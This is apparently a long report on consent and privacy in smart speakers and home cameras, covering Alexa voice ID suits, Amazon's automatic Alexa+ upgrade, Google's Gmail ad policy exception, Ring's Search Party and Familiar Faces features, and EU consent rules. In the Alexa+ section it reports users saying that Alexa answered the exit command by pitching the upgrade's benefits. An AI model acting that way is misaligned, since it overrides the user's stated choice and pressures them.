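Amazon now requires a parent's permission before anyone can use a "kid skill", an add-on its developer has identified as meant for children under 13. Amazon sends the parent a confirmation email, and by default the parent must approve each purchase from Amazon made through such a skill. These rules don't cover everything a child might say to an assistant. A child who asks the kitchen speaker about dinosaurs, for example, may not be using a kid skill.

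### Lawsuits over Siri, Google Assistant and voice identification

At the end of 2024, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action over Siri. The plaintiffs alleged that Siri had recorded them when nobody had activated it and that Apple had shared private conversations with others. Some said they later saw advertisements for things they had discussed. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle similar claims about Google Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

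The payments are weak evidence for the allegations, because companies sometimes settle claims they think they could defeat to avoid the expense and risk of a trial. The claim about accidental recording has better support, since Dubois and colleagues found that smart speakers from both companies sometimes activated without their wake words. There is less evidence for the claim about Siri and advertising, as Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found no interest labels in the data that Apple disclosed.

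A lawsuit over Alexa's voice ID alleges that Amazon makes voiceprints, which are acoustic models of people's voices, without meeting the requirements of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. Amazon denies this. Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*, explains that before a company collects a voiceprint, the act requires it to tell people in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the voiceprint, and to obtain a written release.

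On November 6, 2025, a federal judge let the case go forward on behalf of everyone in Illinois whose voiceprint Amazon had created since June 27, 2014. In March 2026, an appeals court refused to hear Amazon's challenge to that decision. Mediation in February produced no settlement, and the two sides scheduled a second attempt for October 29. No court has decided whether Amazon broke the law.

Amazon could owe $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, even if nobody can show any harm beyond the failure to ask properly for consent. In a hypothetical class of 100,000 people, one negligent violation per person would cost Amazon $100 million.

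The class also includes people who don't own the account. If Ben and his mother, Maria, lived in Illinois, the voice ID he helped her create would make her a member. Ben's approval as the account owner would not settle whether Amazon had properly asked for Maria's. Guests whose voices Alexa recorded without making a voiceprint would not be members.

Amazon lets people delete a voice ID, and it automatically deletes the acoustic model if Alexa hasn't recognized the voice for 18 months. The same limit applies to visual ID, the feature that recognizes faces. Automatic deletion helps people who have forgotten a feature exists.

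### The end of local processing

In 2021, Amazon introduced a way to process Alexa requests on the device, according to SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device*. When the setting "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" was on, the speaker did not send audio to Amazon's servers. Only the Echo Show 10, the Echo Show 15 and the fourth-generation Echo Dot had the option, and it worked only in English and in the United States.

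Amazon ended the setting on March 28, 2025. It emailed customers two weeks earlier, though apparently only those who had the setting on, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. Amazon switched those who did nothing to "Don't save recordings", which meant it would receive their audio but delete it after processing. According to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* (2025), Amazon also deleted their saved recordings, and voice ID stopped working while they kept the new setting.

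Amazon said it discontinued the setting because Alexa's new generative AI features depended on cloud processing. It also said it was concentrating on the privacy controls that customers used most. Fewer than 0.03% of customers used the setting, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*.

The percentage is a poor measure of how many people wanted the option, because most customers may never have had it. If only one customer in 20 owned a suitable device and used it in English in the United States, up to 0.6% of those who could turn the setting on did so. That would still be very few, but owners had to know about the setting and turn it on themselves. Many more would probably have kept it if it had been on by default.

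Umar Iqbal, the computer scientist who led the audit of Alexa's advertising, partly supports Amazon's technical argument. In an interview with his university, WashU, he said Echo speakers and phones lack the computing power to run large AI models. But he thought Amazon could have given users more control over their data while still using such models, and he pointed to Apple's safeguards on what its devices send to the cloud.

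Amazon's argument also explains why Alexa+ needs the cloud more clearly than why people who didn't want Alexa+ had to lose the older option. The real obstacle may have been the cost of maintaining a separate system for a tiny number of customers. The Amazon division that makes Alexa devices reportedly lost $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

Jackson takes the change as a sign that Amazon was collecting more voice data to train its AI. Amazon did receive more audio, but it promised to delete these customers' recordings after processing them, so the change alone doesn't show that it trained models on their voices. However, Amazon keeps transcripts of the recordings for 30 days and says it uses them partly to improve its services.

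A feature with a similar name, Local Voice Control, remains. It lets some Echo devices turn on lights and carry out a few other requests when the internet is down. Once the connection returns, the device sends the recording to Amazon. Customers can turn this feature off, but then Alexa can't carry out these requests during an outage. They can also press a button that, according to Amazon, cuts the power to the microphones. This keeps audio from leaving the room, but Alexa can't take spoken requests until someone turns the microphones back on.

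### The automatic switch to Alexa+

Alexa+ was opt-in at first, and Amazon says tens of millions of customers joined its early-access program. The new version could hold longer conversations, order meals, book rides and arrange home repairs. Users could also email it a school schedule and have it add the dates to the family calendar.

Around the start of 2026, Amazon began moving members of Prime, its paid subscription program, to Alexa+ without asking them. TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* quotes a message telling members that the upgrade "won't require any action from you". Members could not decline the upgrade beforehand, but they could return to the earlier version afterward by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+".

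Some members apparently missed the message and noticed the upgrade only when Alexa began to sound different, according to Reddit complaints described in *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* (Ticong, 2026). Several said the exit command didn't work, and a few said Alexa responded by explaining the benefits of the upgrade. Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) mentions a user who went back to the old version, found it full of advertisements and returned to Alexa+.

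People who are content with a change have little reason to post about it, so these complaints can't show how many members objected. Some Reddit users liked the new assistant, but the strongest complaints were about not having been asked, an objection that applies however good the assistant is.

The exit command also leaves Follow Up Mode on, so after someone leaves Alexa+, Alexa still listens for further requests without the wake word unless that person has turned the mode off. On some Echo Show devices, the mode also lets a person interrupt Alexa without the wake word when the camera detects them facing the screen. A member who never asked for Alexa+ and left it the same day could therefore still have a speaker that listens for longer than it did before.

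Saying "Alexa, turn off Follow Up Mode" would fix this, but only for customers who knew the upgrade had turned it on. An exit command that restored all earlier settings would have been fairer, because customers had not chosen the change.

The switch also made the number of Alexa+ users a less reliable measure of how many people wanted the new assistant. During early access, joining was reasonable evidence that a person wanted it. Once Amazon began adding members automatically, the total also included people who had done nothing to join. To find out how many were satisfied, researchers would need to know how many members used the new features and how many tried to leave, including those who failed.

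### Outside services and payments

Amazon has since connected Alexa+ to more businesses. PPC Land reported that Amazon planned to add Expedia for hotels, Yelp and Angi for home services, and Square for beauty appointments during 2026. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, said a useful assistant had to connect with the services people used every day. In July, Amazon (2026) announced that another group of companies, including Priceline, Lyft, Virgin Atlantic, Headspace and Greyhound, would begin building their services for Alexa+ later in the year.

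Amazon also let customers pay through Amazon Wallet, which uses the payment method already saved in their account. Mehrotra (2026), in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*, described this as instant voice checkout for bookings. Amazon reports that customers use the services connected to Alexa+ six times as much, apparently compared with the original Alexa. Using these services is optional, and the increase suggests that many people find them useful.

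These additions give customers more choice than the automatic upgrade did, because normally nothing happens unless a customer wants to book something. But Amazon has some influence over when customers consider booking. It tells developers that Alexa will present a service "at the moment customers need it" and use information about the customer to make the service relevant immediately.

By default, Amazon doesn't share customers' personal information with developers of Alexa skills, but with Alexa+ it may give them "relevant information" from earlier interactions. In Amazon's example, a music service receives details of past conversations about snorkeling gear and beaches so it can make a vacation playlist.

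The example is harmless, but Amazon doesn't list what else could count as relevant. If Ben books a ride to Maria's clinic, the driver needs the address and may need to know that she walks slowly. Ben's earlier questions about memory loss might also seem relevant, and he can't tell from Amazon's explanation whether it would share them.

When a customer buys something directly from a skill developer using payment details stored at Amazon, Amazon sends the developer more information. This may include the customer's name, email, phone number and addresses, plus the last four digits of the payment card. Amazon does not share the full card number. Voice purchasing settings, such as a spoken code, may not apply when customers have given their payment details directly to a developer.

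Purchases can also be harder to reverse than settings. Amazon refunds accidental digital purchases if the customer asks within seven days, but refunds for meals and other non-digital purchases from outside businesses depend on each business's policy. A household that has ordered paper towels by voice for years may have learned to expect that mistakes are easy to fix, which may not be true of a hotel booking.

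Ben saved his card with Amazon to buy household goods, and he may never have imagined using it to pay an airline through a speaker. He has a real choice about whether to use the new checkout, but using it takes very little effort, largely because Amazon already has his card.

### Wearables and tablets

Amazon's newest products extend the assistant beyond the living room. They include a tablet with Alexa+ and two kinds of device from Bee, one worn on the body and the other attached magnetically to a phone. Bee, which Amazon bought in 2025, had an earlier wristband that transcribed the wearer's conversations. Amazon says Bee's devices are "designed to remember the moments that matter most" and will have new connections to Alexa+ and Amazon's store.

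Buying a separate device is a clearer decision than receiving a software update, so customers are more likely to know what they have chosen, but the people around them are no more likely to know about it. A visitor to Ben's home can look for a speaker on the kitchen counter and ask him to unplug it, but may not notice a small device on his clothing. Ben could also carry the device into homes whose owners had decided against having an assistant.

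### Gemini for Home and Google's promise about Gmail

Google introduced Gemini for Home, its replacement for Google Assistant on speakers and displays, in October 2025 through an early-access program that households had to ask to join. Requiring a request was better for consent than Amazon's automatic upgrade, but Amazon had also begun with volunteers, so the first stage of a launch is not good evidence of how a company will treat everyone else.

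Google's larger change in 2026 involved email and advertising. Since 2017, the company had promised not to base ads on the contents of people's Gmail messages. In January 2026, it introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets its AI use information from Gmail and Google Photos to answer questions. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* described the Search version as an opt-in feature for paying subscribers. That version reached all users in the United States in March, and by November it was also available in Japan, Taiwan, Singapore and several other places.

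The connection is off by default, but according to Google, connecting Gmail and Photos gives access to all its Search services, including Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels and Translate. Google doesn't train AI models directly on the inbox, but it does train them on summaries and excerpts of relevant messages, and the summary of a short email may contain the whole email. Human reviewers also see some of this material after Google has taken steps to remove personal information.

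Google advises people not to connect these apps if they contain confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any inbox that someone has used for years. It would rule out Ben's, because a reminder from Maria's clinic is so short that a summary might repeat it in full.

Before Google changed its promise, a journalist asked the company whether it used Personal Intelligence to choose ads. Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails* reports that a spokesperson said this was "not the case today" but did not rule it out for the future. Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that users shouldn't have to depend on a journalist's questions to learn how their email might affect advertising.

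On October 16, Google added an exception to its privacy policy. The company still promises not to use content from Gmail, Drive or Photos to personalize advertisements, unless people choose to share that content with another Google service that can show personalized advertisements. In *Blink and you missed it*, Ghedin (2026) sets the old and new sentences side by side and credits Android Authority with noticing the change first, a week after it took effect.

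In its defense, Google says connecting the apps is optional. It also says that advertisers can't see a person's inbox, that ads won't be based directly on the inbox or photo library, and that it doesn't use sensitive subjects such as health to personalize ads. But *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026) points out that, according to Google's help page, Search may draw on summaries, excerpts and inferences from these apps, and "that same info may be used to show you ads".

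Under the rule on health, Ben shouldn't see advertisements for memory treatments because of Maria's diagnosis. He might still see one for a café near the clinic if he asks Search where to have lunch after her appointment. The new wording about advertising concerns Search, so a question to a Gemini speaker may not have the same effect.

Someone who connected Gmail in March did so before Google added the exception to the promise in its policy. By late October, that connection could affect the ads they saw. They had opted in to get better answers, and Google treated that choice as covering a use that it had said, when they opted in, it wasn't making. European rules require consent to be specific, so the opt-in would be a weak basis for the new use, although Google might rely on another legal ground.

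People can disconnect the apps, but opting out limits Personal Intelligence, according to the headline of Digital Trends' *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads* (2026). Android Authority's *Google makes a privacy policy exception* (2026) lists five steps to reach the setting and warns that earlier data may remain in people's search history, which they have to delete separately. People can also turn off personalized advertising across their Google accounts. That should limit the new use without disconnecting the apps, but they would need to know that the two settings are related.

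### Small steps and lost choices

The changes differ in what happened to a customer who did nothing, how that customer could learn of them, and whether refusing was possible.

| Change | If the customer did nothing | Notice | Chance to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of Alexa recordings, before 2019 reports | Recordings could go to reviewers | General statements about improving Alexa | Less clear than the setting Amazon added later |
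| End of local processing, March 2025 | Amazon received audio, then deleted it | Email two weeks before, apparently only to people using the setting | None, except not speaking to Alexa |
| Move to Alexa+, early 2026 | Prime members got the new assistant | A message that some members apparently missed | Only afterward |
| Outside services and Amazon Wallet, July 2026 | No booking or payment | Public announcement | Yes, for each purchase |
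| Connecting Gmail to Google Search, 2026 | Gmail stayed unconnected | Explanation when connecting | Yes |
| Advertising exception, October 2026 | Existing connections came under the new terms | Revised privacy policy | By disconnecting or changing advertising settings |

Only the end of local processing removed a choice outright. Customers who had decided not to send Amazon their audio could no longer use Alexa by voice without sending it. The change affected very few people, and Amazon moved them to the most protective setting that remained. But Jackson points out that some may have bought a device because it met their privacy needs, and they could not replace it at no cost.

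The move to Alexa+ affected far more people but took less from each. Members could not refuse it beforehand and had only an imperfect way to leave afterward. Google's advertising exception is harder to classify. It looks like a small step because it added only a few words to a policy and people could still withdraw, but it changed the terms of a choice they had already made.

The new services and payments come closest to the gradual expansion that critics describe, with each addition optional and most of them useful. They also fit the rival view best, since a customer who is pleased with one ride has a good reason to book another. In the other cases, the company didn't wait for customers to become more willing. When Amazon upgrades a Prime member automatically, it doesn't ask first, so the member's acceptance isn't evidence that repeated requests wore them down or that experience persuaded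 them.

The added protections have a similar weakness. Apple's new default and Amazon's clearer opt-out came after journalists exposed human review, a kind of oversight that customers could hardly have exercised themselves. Amazon also introduced local processing, a protection that lasted about four years. A family may keep a smart speaker for longer than that, so the privacy settings that persuaded them to buy it may disappear while they still own it.

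## Ring cameras and the public reaction to new features

The automatic switch to Alexa+ annoyed some Prime members, but an advertisement for Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras caused a national controversy. In February 2026, Ring used a Super Bowl ad to promote a feature that looks for lost dogs, which many viewers saw as a surveillance network. Their reaction shows that people can notice gradual change, but the feature had already been on by default for months, and it stayed on by default afterward.

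### From doorbell to police requests

A Ring doorbell films whoever comes to the door and lets the owner see and answer them by phone. Amazon bought the company in 2018 for $1.15 billion, according to journalist David Pogue's *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*. Ring also worked with police, who could use its Neighbors app to ask residents for footage. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) says Ring had partnerships with more than 400 police departments in 2019. When Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for new figures in 2025, Amazon (2025) reported 2,723 police departments on the app's service for public agencies. As more departments joined, more of them could receive a household's video, but nothing the owner could see on the doorbell changed.

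Ring has sometimes reduced police access to users' data as well as expanded it. Markey (2025) credits Amazon with making it clearer that owners could refuse to share footage, and with no longer forwarding users' posts about incidents to police. In January 2024, Ring dropped the tool that let police publicly ask for footage in the app, Roth reported in The Verge. It now runs a similar tool, Community Requests, with Axon, the maker of Tasers. Owners choose which clips to send, if any. Police can also obtain footage without the owner's agreement, either with a warrant or from Ring in a life-threatening emergency.

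Face recognition took longer to arrive. *Amazon tells senator it's considered face-scanning doorbells* (O'Brien, 2019) reports that in 2019 Amazon described it to Markey as a "contemplated, but unreleased feature". Markey later wrote that Amazon had declined to say whether it planned to add it. People who bought a doorbell that year therefore had little basis for deciding whether they would accept one that could recognize visitors.

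In 2023, the FTC accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' videos. Pogue writes that, according to the agency, one employee spent months watching women in their homes. Ring settled for $5.8 million and changed its security procedures, but did not admit to all the charges. A woman who put a camera in her living room had agreed to let Ring store the video, but not to let its staff watch her whenever they liked. The camera would have worked normally throughout, so she could not have learned about the risk by using it.

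### Recognizing people and looking for dogs

Familiar Faces, one of two AI features Ring announced in September 2025, recognizes people. Once an owner turns it on, Ring's software analyzes faces that appear on camera, and the owner can name them. If the owner has named a visitor Emma, for example, the alert for her next visit reads "Emma at Front Door" instead of "person detected". Amazon says this helps owners reduce alerts about people who come and go every day.

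Search Party uses AI to look for missing dogs. When someone reports one in the Ring app, the feature checks saved video from nearby outdoor cameras for an animal that looks like it. If a camera may have filmed the dog, the camera's owner receives the clip and a photo of the dog and can share the clip, contact the dog's owner or do nothing. A search ends after a few hours unless the dog's owner renews it. Search Party can't search cameras without a subscription for saving video.

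| | Familiar Faces | Search Party |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout began | December 2025 | November 2025 |
| If the owner does nothing | Off | On for eligible outdoor cameras |
| Who starts the search | The camera's owner, by turning the feature on | Anyone in the United States who reports a lost dog |
| What the software compares | Faces with faces it has already seen | Dogs with a photo of the missing one |
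| Who learns of a match | The camera's owner | The camera's owner, then neighbors if the owner shares the clip |

Ring says Search Party does not identify people, but they can still appear in its results. If the software wrongly matches a neighbor's terrier to the missing dog, the camera's owner may receive a clip of the neighbor walking it. According to Ring's *Be a hero in your neighborhood*, a clip the owner shares appears as a comment on the lost-dog post, where others nearby may see it.

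According to the same page, people with shared access to a camera can send clips but can't control the Search Party settings. If Ben owned a Ring doorbell and gave his mother, Maria, shared access, she could send a clip of the street but couldn't take the doorbell out of the search.

The two defaults also differ in how firm they are. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked Ring to promise that Familiar Faces would always be off by default, Ring (2025) replied only that customers "have control over whether they want to turn on familiar faces."

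### Before the advertisement

Ring emailed customers about Search Party around September 30, 2025, and told them they could turn it off. *Ring's new Search Party feature is on by default* reported the default setting that week, and T3's *New Ring cameras get Search Party feature that can find lost dogs* called it the catch. By the Super Bowl on February 8, 2026, customers had been able to read about the feature for more than four months, and cameras that received it in November had been taking part for 10 to 14 weeks.

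Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder and chief executive, told Pogue that the company had sent several emails to tens of millions of customers and heard no objections. His account leaves out some early criticism. Reporters had questioned the default, and the EFF had asked whether Ring could search its cameras for a person's face, which Ring said it couldn't do. The reaction after the game was much larger.

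In early February, shortly before the advertisement, Amazon also began letting people without Ring cameras start searches. Owners who had left Search Party on in November had accepted, at most, searches started by other Ring users. The same setting now allowed searches started by anyone in the country who reported a dog missing nearby. The extension may be harmless, but it changed what owners had allowed by leaving the setting on.

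### The advertisement and the reaction

Ring's 30-second Super Bowl advertisement showed a family finding its dog through a network of cameras, with beams spreading from the houses. Janjevic (2026), in *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry*, reports that nearly 125 million people watched the game. Viewers called the feature sinister and said they would turn it off. On February 10, the EFF warned that Ring could one day combine neighborhood searches with face recognition.

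Markey (2026) wrote to Amazon the next day to demand that it end Familiar Faces, citing the backlash as proof of "overwhelming opposition" to the underlying technology. The evidence for that opposition came mostly from social media. *The "Search Party" Backfire* (Stromberg) cites a finding that nearly 50% of online conversations about Ring in the week after the game were negative and 14% were positive. Those figures count conversations rather than people, and don't separate Ring owners from everyone else.

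Ring replied that Search Party couldn't process human biometrics. A spokesperson said Ring's features were "not capable of that today" when asked whether it might later track people, and that she knew of no plans to change this. Siminoff told Pogue he had considered a similar feature for missing children and people with dementia who wander, though Ring wasn't actively working on one. Ben might be very glad to have such a feature if Maria went missing on a winter night, but it would require the cameras to look for a person, which is what the critics had feared.

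On February 12, Ring and Flock Safety, which runs license-plate cameras for police departments, announced that they had canceled a planned partnership. It would have let Ring owners who answered a Community Request send footage to police through Flock's system. The Associated Press, in *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), notes that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock. Ring said the integration would have taken more time and resources than expected and did not mention the advertisement. The timing suggests that the backlash played a part, but Ring's explanation may also be true, since a project can stop being worth the time and resources once it is unpopular.

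Some of the anger came from false claims online that Ring was already sharing video with Flock, although the integration never launched. Siminoff thought people were overreacting because they didn't understand that owners decide whether to share each clip. But many critics correctly objected that Ring included cameras in a search without asking their owners. Owners decide whether to share a clip only after the software has searched their video.

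### Why the advertisement got more attention than the emails

The emails and the advertisement described the same feature. An owner reading an email about a setting is likely to think about one camera, and letting one camera look for a lost dog seems a small favor. The advertisement showed a whole neighborhood of cameras searching together. It may have accidentally shown people what many small permissions add up to, which separate consent requests fail to do.

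Other explanations are possible. The advertisement reached people who had never received Ring's emails, including people without a camera, who had only the risks to consider. Pogue also points to fear of federal immigration raids, which had made many Americans more worried about surveillance than in previous years. A company could test the earlier explanation by sending some owners a plain description of the setting and others a map of all the nearby cameras that would search with theirs, then comparing how many turned it off.

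### What changed and what stayed the same

Markey asked Amazon to end Familiar Faces, and many viewers objected to Search Party, but Ring canceled the Flock partnership.

| | Before the Super Bowl | By autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search Party | On by default | Still on by default |
| Familiar Faces | Available to owners who turned it on | Still available |
| Flock partnership | Planned but not launched | Canceled |
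| Community Requests | Running with Axon | Still running with Axon |
| Default encryption | Ring's cloud services could read stored video | New system rolling out, with limits on Ring's access |

Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now* describes Search Party as on by default and explains how to turn it off. Siminoff said he had no intention of shutting the feature down. He did regret the advertisement's graphic, and said he would have used that moment to explain that owners choose whether to respond.

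Canceling the partnership closed off one way police might have received footage in the future. But it didn't help owners who had never heard of Search Party, whose cameras would keep searching until they changed the setting. Public pressure may work better against a planned partnership than against a default. A company can cancel a plan with one announcement, but if it turns off by default a feature that depends on wide participation, it would lose most of the network because few owners change their settings.

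The new encryption may matter more to owners. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes a system in which Ring deletes its copy of the keys to a customer's video after 24 hours. After that, Ring can process the video only if the customer's app supplies a key. This should make it much harder for staff to browse old recordings, the conduct at issue in the FTC case. Ring began introducing the system in September 2026 and plans to make it the default for all customers. End-to-end encryption gives Ring no keys at all, and Amazon refused in 2022 to make it the default.

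Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page, calls the change a victory for people who had protested against Ring. Amazon's announcement mentioned neither the protests nor the advertisement, so it is hard to say how much either contributed to the change. The new system also lets Ring use its keys for features that are active on an account. Search Party is active unless the owner turns it off, so the encryption probably limits how far back Ring can search on its own but doesn't remove any cameras from the search.

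### Whether owners opted out

Ring does not appear to have published how many owners turned off Search Party before or after the game. Some customers obtained refunds, according to BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott*, and a few filmed themselves smashing their cameras. In June, Kenney's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of Their Ring Doorbell Cameras?* (2026) reported that users were starting to get rid of their cameras. These reports don't establish how many owners did so, and there is no sign that large numbers did.

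The missing figure would help distinguish erosion from learning if it separated owners who opened the setting and left it on from those who never opened it.

The benefit is also hard to judge. Amazon says Search Party has reunited more than one dog a day with its owner, and that people posted more than a million reports of lost or found pets in the app in a year. One reunion a day would be about one for every 2,700 reports, but that ratio is not a success rate, because many reports concern cats or animals that someone has already found, and many never started a search. Ring would have to publish the number of searches for anyone to calculate a success rate.

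Individual opt-outs would also do little to keep passersby out of searches. Suppose a street has eight eligible cameras and each owner independently has a 50% chance of opting out. A pedestrian would avoid the search only if all eight owners opted out, and the chance that at least one camera still takes part is 99.6% (1 − 0.5^8).

### Lawsuits over face recognition

Visitors to homes with Ring cameras have begun to object in court. In June 2026, *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026) reported on a proposed class action over Ring's Familiar Faces feature. Amazon and Ring sought dismissal in September. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their faces, and that broader state laws can't support biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorize (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy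 lawsuit*).

Courts ordinarily expect plaintiffs to show that the defendant's conduct affected them. But a visitor can't tell from the street whether an owner has turned on Familiar Faces, and the records that would show this belong to Ring and its customers. People who received no notice may therefore struggle to prove that they should have received it.

Google faces similar claims over Familiar Face Detection, a feature of its Nest cameras and doorbells. *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) describes three suits filed between June 29 and July 17. A federal judge combined them on September 4 as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation* and gave the plaintiffs until October 19 to file a joint complaint. The plaintiffs allege that once an owner turns the feature on, Google analyzes the face of everyone who comes into view, including children, and stores the images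 whether or not they match someone the owner has named, though no court has found Google liable.

Face recognition at the front door is becoming more common. In October, Apple announced home cameras and a doorbell that can recognize familiar faces, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026). Amazon had already defended Ring by telling Markey that face recognition was "a common feature in smart security cameras and therefore one that customers expect." Hartzog et al.'s *Privacy Nicks* describes a similar loop, in which a practice becomes more acceptable because it is common. Even if customers do expect face recognition, the people they film may not.

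### Why an owner can't consent for a passer-by

When Markey asked how Ring would obtain informed consent from passers-by, delivery workers and guests, Amazon said it reminds owners to obey any laws that require consent. This leaves owners to ask for consent, which they usually can't do in time. The software has to analyze a face to decide whether it is familiar, so it may already have analyzed a stranger's face by the time the stranger reaches the door.

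Ben can let Ring store video of himself and can choose what to put on his own wall, but he can't consent to the use of a courier's face, just as he couldn't consent to a medical test on her behalf. Surveys have found that bystanders often have different worries from owners, so his willingness isn't a good indication of hers either.

Withdrawing would be harder still. Amazon says people who appear in someone else's recording should contact the device's owner. SmarterArticles quotes Amazon as saying its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If one door in 50 had Familiar Faces turned on, a driver making 150 stops would pass about three such cameras a day, with a 95% chance of passing at least one. She would not know which households to contact. Warning signs at the gates would inform her, but she would still have little choice, because she could avoid the cameras only by not delivering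 the parcels.

Ring has also given different accounts of how long it keeps data on unnamed faces. It told Markey that it deletes this reference data after 30 days. It told the EFF that it deletes an unnamed profile if the person doesn't reappear within the owner's video storage period, which it gave as 30 to 180 days. Under the second rule, Ring might never delete the unnamed profile of a driver who came every week.

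Owners can reasonably reply that people have always been able to look through a peephole and remember a face without needing the caller's consent, and that a household has a real interest in knowing who is at its door. These points could justify some filming without consent, but only because the household needs it and the filming intrudes little, not because the owner tapped "enable". Unlike a person at a peephole, Ring's system also sends the face to a company's servers and can recognize the same person again when nobody is watching.

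Ben might want Familiar Faces to alert him if Maria leaves the house at night. His worry is a good reason to want an alert, but the feature would also analyze the faces of her carer, the neighbors and the courier. A door sensor could alert him if the door opened at two in the morning, without recording anyone's face.

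## Legal rules and designs meant to keep consent meaningful

Ring owners can turn off the Search Party feature only if they know it is on, and turning it off does little for a courier who passes other cameras on the same street. Clearer notices might inform the owners, but they would not give the courier more control. People can lose control over a home assistant because they don't know what it does, are tired of answering requests, leave default settings unchanged, grant separate permissions that add up, or have no acceptable alternative. A measure that reduces one of these problems can make another worse.

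### New purposes under European law

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied the GDPR to assistants like Alexa in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). The guidelines start from the user's expectation that the assistant will interpret a request and respond, for example by switching on a light. A company can process a registered user's voice for this purpose without separate consent, because the processing is necessary to provide the service.

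Other uses need their own justification. The EDPB says a company generally can't treat training its software or having staff review recordings as part of the service, because the assistant works without them. Advertising always requires consent. Recognizing people by their voices requires explicit consent, and the company should offer another way to identify them.

When a company wants to use existing data for a new purpose, it can ask for consent to that purpose. Otherwise, unless a law provides for the new use, it must check whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, lists five main criteria for this test: the link between the purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person, and the safeguards. The test prevents a company from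 treating consent to one use as permission for every use, but the company itself makes the first judgment about compatibility, and users may never learn that it did.

The EDPB also criticizes companies that require one account for an assistant, email, shopping and other services. In its example, the user has to accept a 30-page privacy policy covering all of them, which the EDPB considers too long and complex to meet the GDPR's transparency rules. It recommends a clearly separate policy section on the assistant and a separate opt-in for each purpose that depends on consent. These measures help users understand what they are agreeing to, but they also increase the number of consent requests users have to answer.

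If a user withdraws consent to training, the company must stop training models on that person's data and must delete the data unless it has another valid reason to keep it. It doesn't have to delete a model it has already trained. The EDPB adds that companies should explain clearly and measurably how deleting data will affect the service, rather than vaguely warn that the service will get worse.

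Some of the EDPB's recommendations protect people who never open a settings page, because the company has to act instead of the user. Companies should store as little as possible by default, delete recordings made by mistake as soon as they discover them, and set their own time limits for keeping data even if users can delete it themselves.

The guidelines are weaker on bystanders. Companies must inform everyone whose data the assistant processes, including people without an account, but the EDPB concedes that this could be "especially difficult to fulfil in practice". Recognizing Ben's voice may involve analyzing his mother Maria's to tell them apart. According to a 2026 EDPB summary, consent is invalid if a person feels compelled to give it or would suffer for refusing. By that standard, a carer's consent to a camera is invalid if she agrees because she fears losing her job.

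### The Digital Omnibus and repeated requests

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that one aim was to limit consent fatigue. The Commission wanted websites to follow automatic signals from a person's browser, so that people could set their preferences once instead of answering a banner on every site.

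The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21, 2026, and rejected the signals. Under its version, people could refuse a request with one click, and a company would then have to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The Commission had proposed six months. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany wanted three.

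We can estimate the waiting period's effect using the earlier illustration, in which people refuse 90% of requests but an acceptance is permanent. Suppose the company asks as often as the rule allows for three years, starting on the first day.

| Minimum wait | Requests in three years | Share who have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 7 | 52% |
| Four months | 10 | 65% |
| Three months | 13 | 75% |

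A longer wait slows the rise but doesn't stop it, because the rule doesn't make acceptances expire. The figures again assume that each answer is independent of the last.

EDRi's *Privacy Signals A Simple Guide* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, argues that privacy signals could make consent more meaningful and needn't be limited to a single yes or no. For example, a person could refuse tracking for advertising but allow a particular use by a trusted service. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organization, also opposed dropping the signals. Fifteen industry groups, however, warned of legal uncertainty and a heavier burden on smaller companies, according to MLex's *Consent provision in EU 'digital omnibus' raises concerns, industry groups say*.

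A standing refusal seems easier to justify than a standing acceptance. Ben can refuse all future uses of his data without understanding each one, but he can't give informed consent to uses that nobody has described to him.

The Council's text also lists six purposes for which companies would not need consent to store or read information on a device. They include measuring advertisements matched only to the page a person is viewing, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The debate has been about websites, but the underlying rule covers connected devices in general, and the EDPB applies it to smart speakers. The four-month wait could therefore apply when a speaker's maker asks to read data from the device. It would be less likely to apply to video already on the company's servers.

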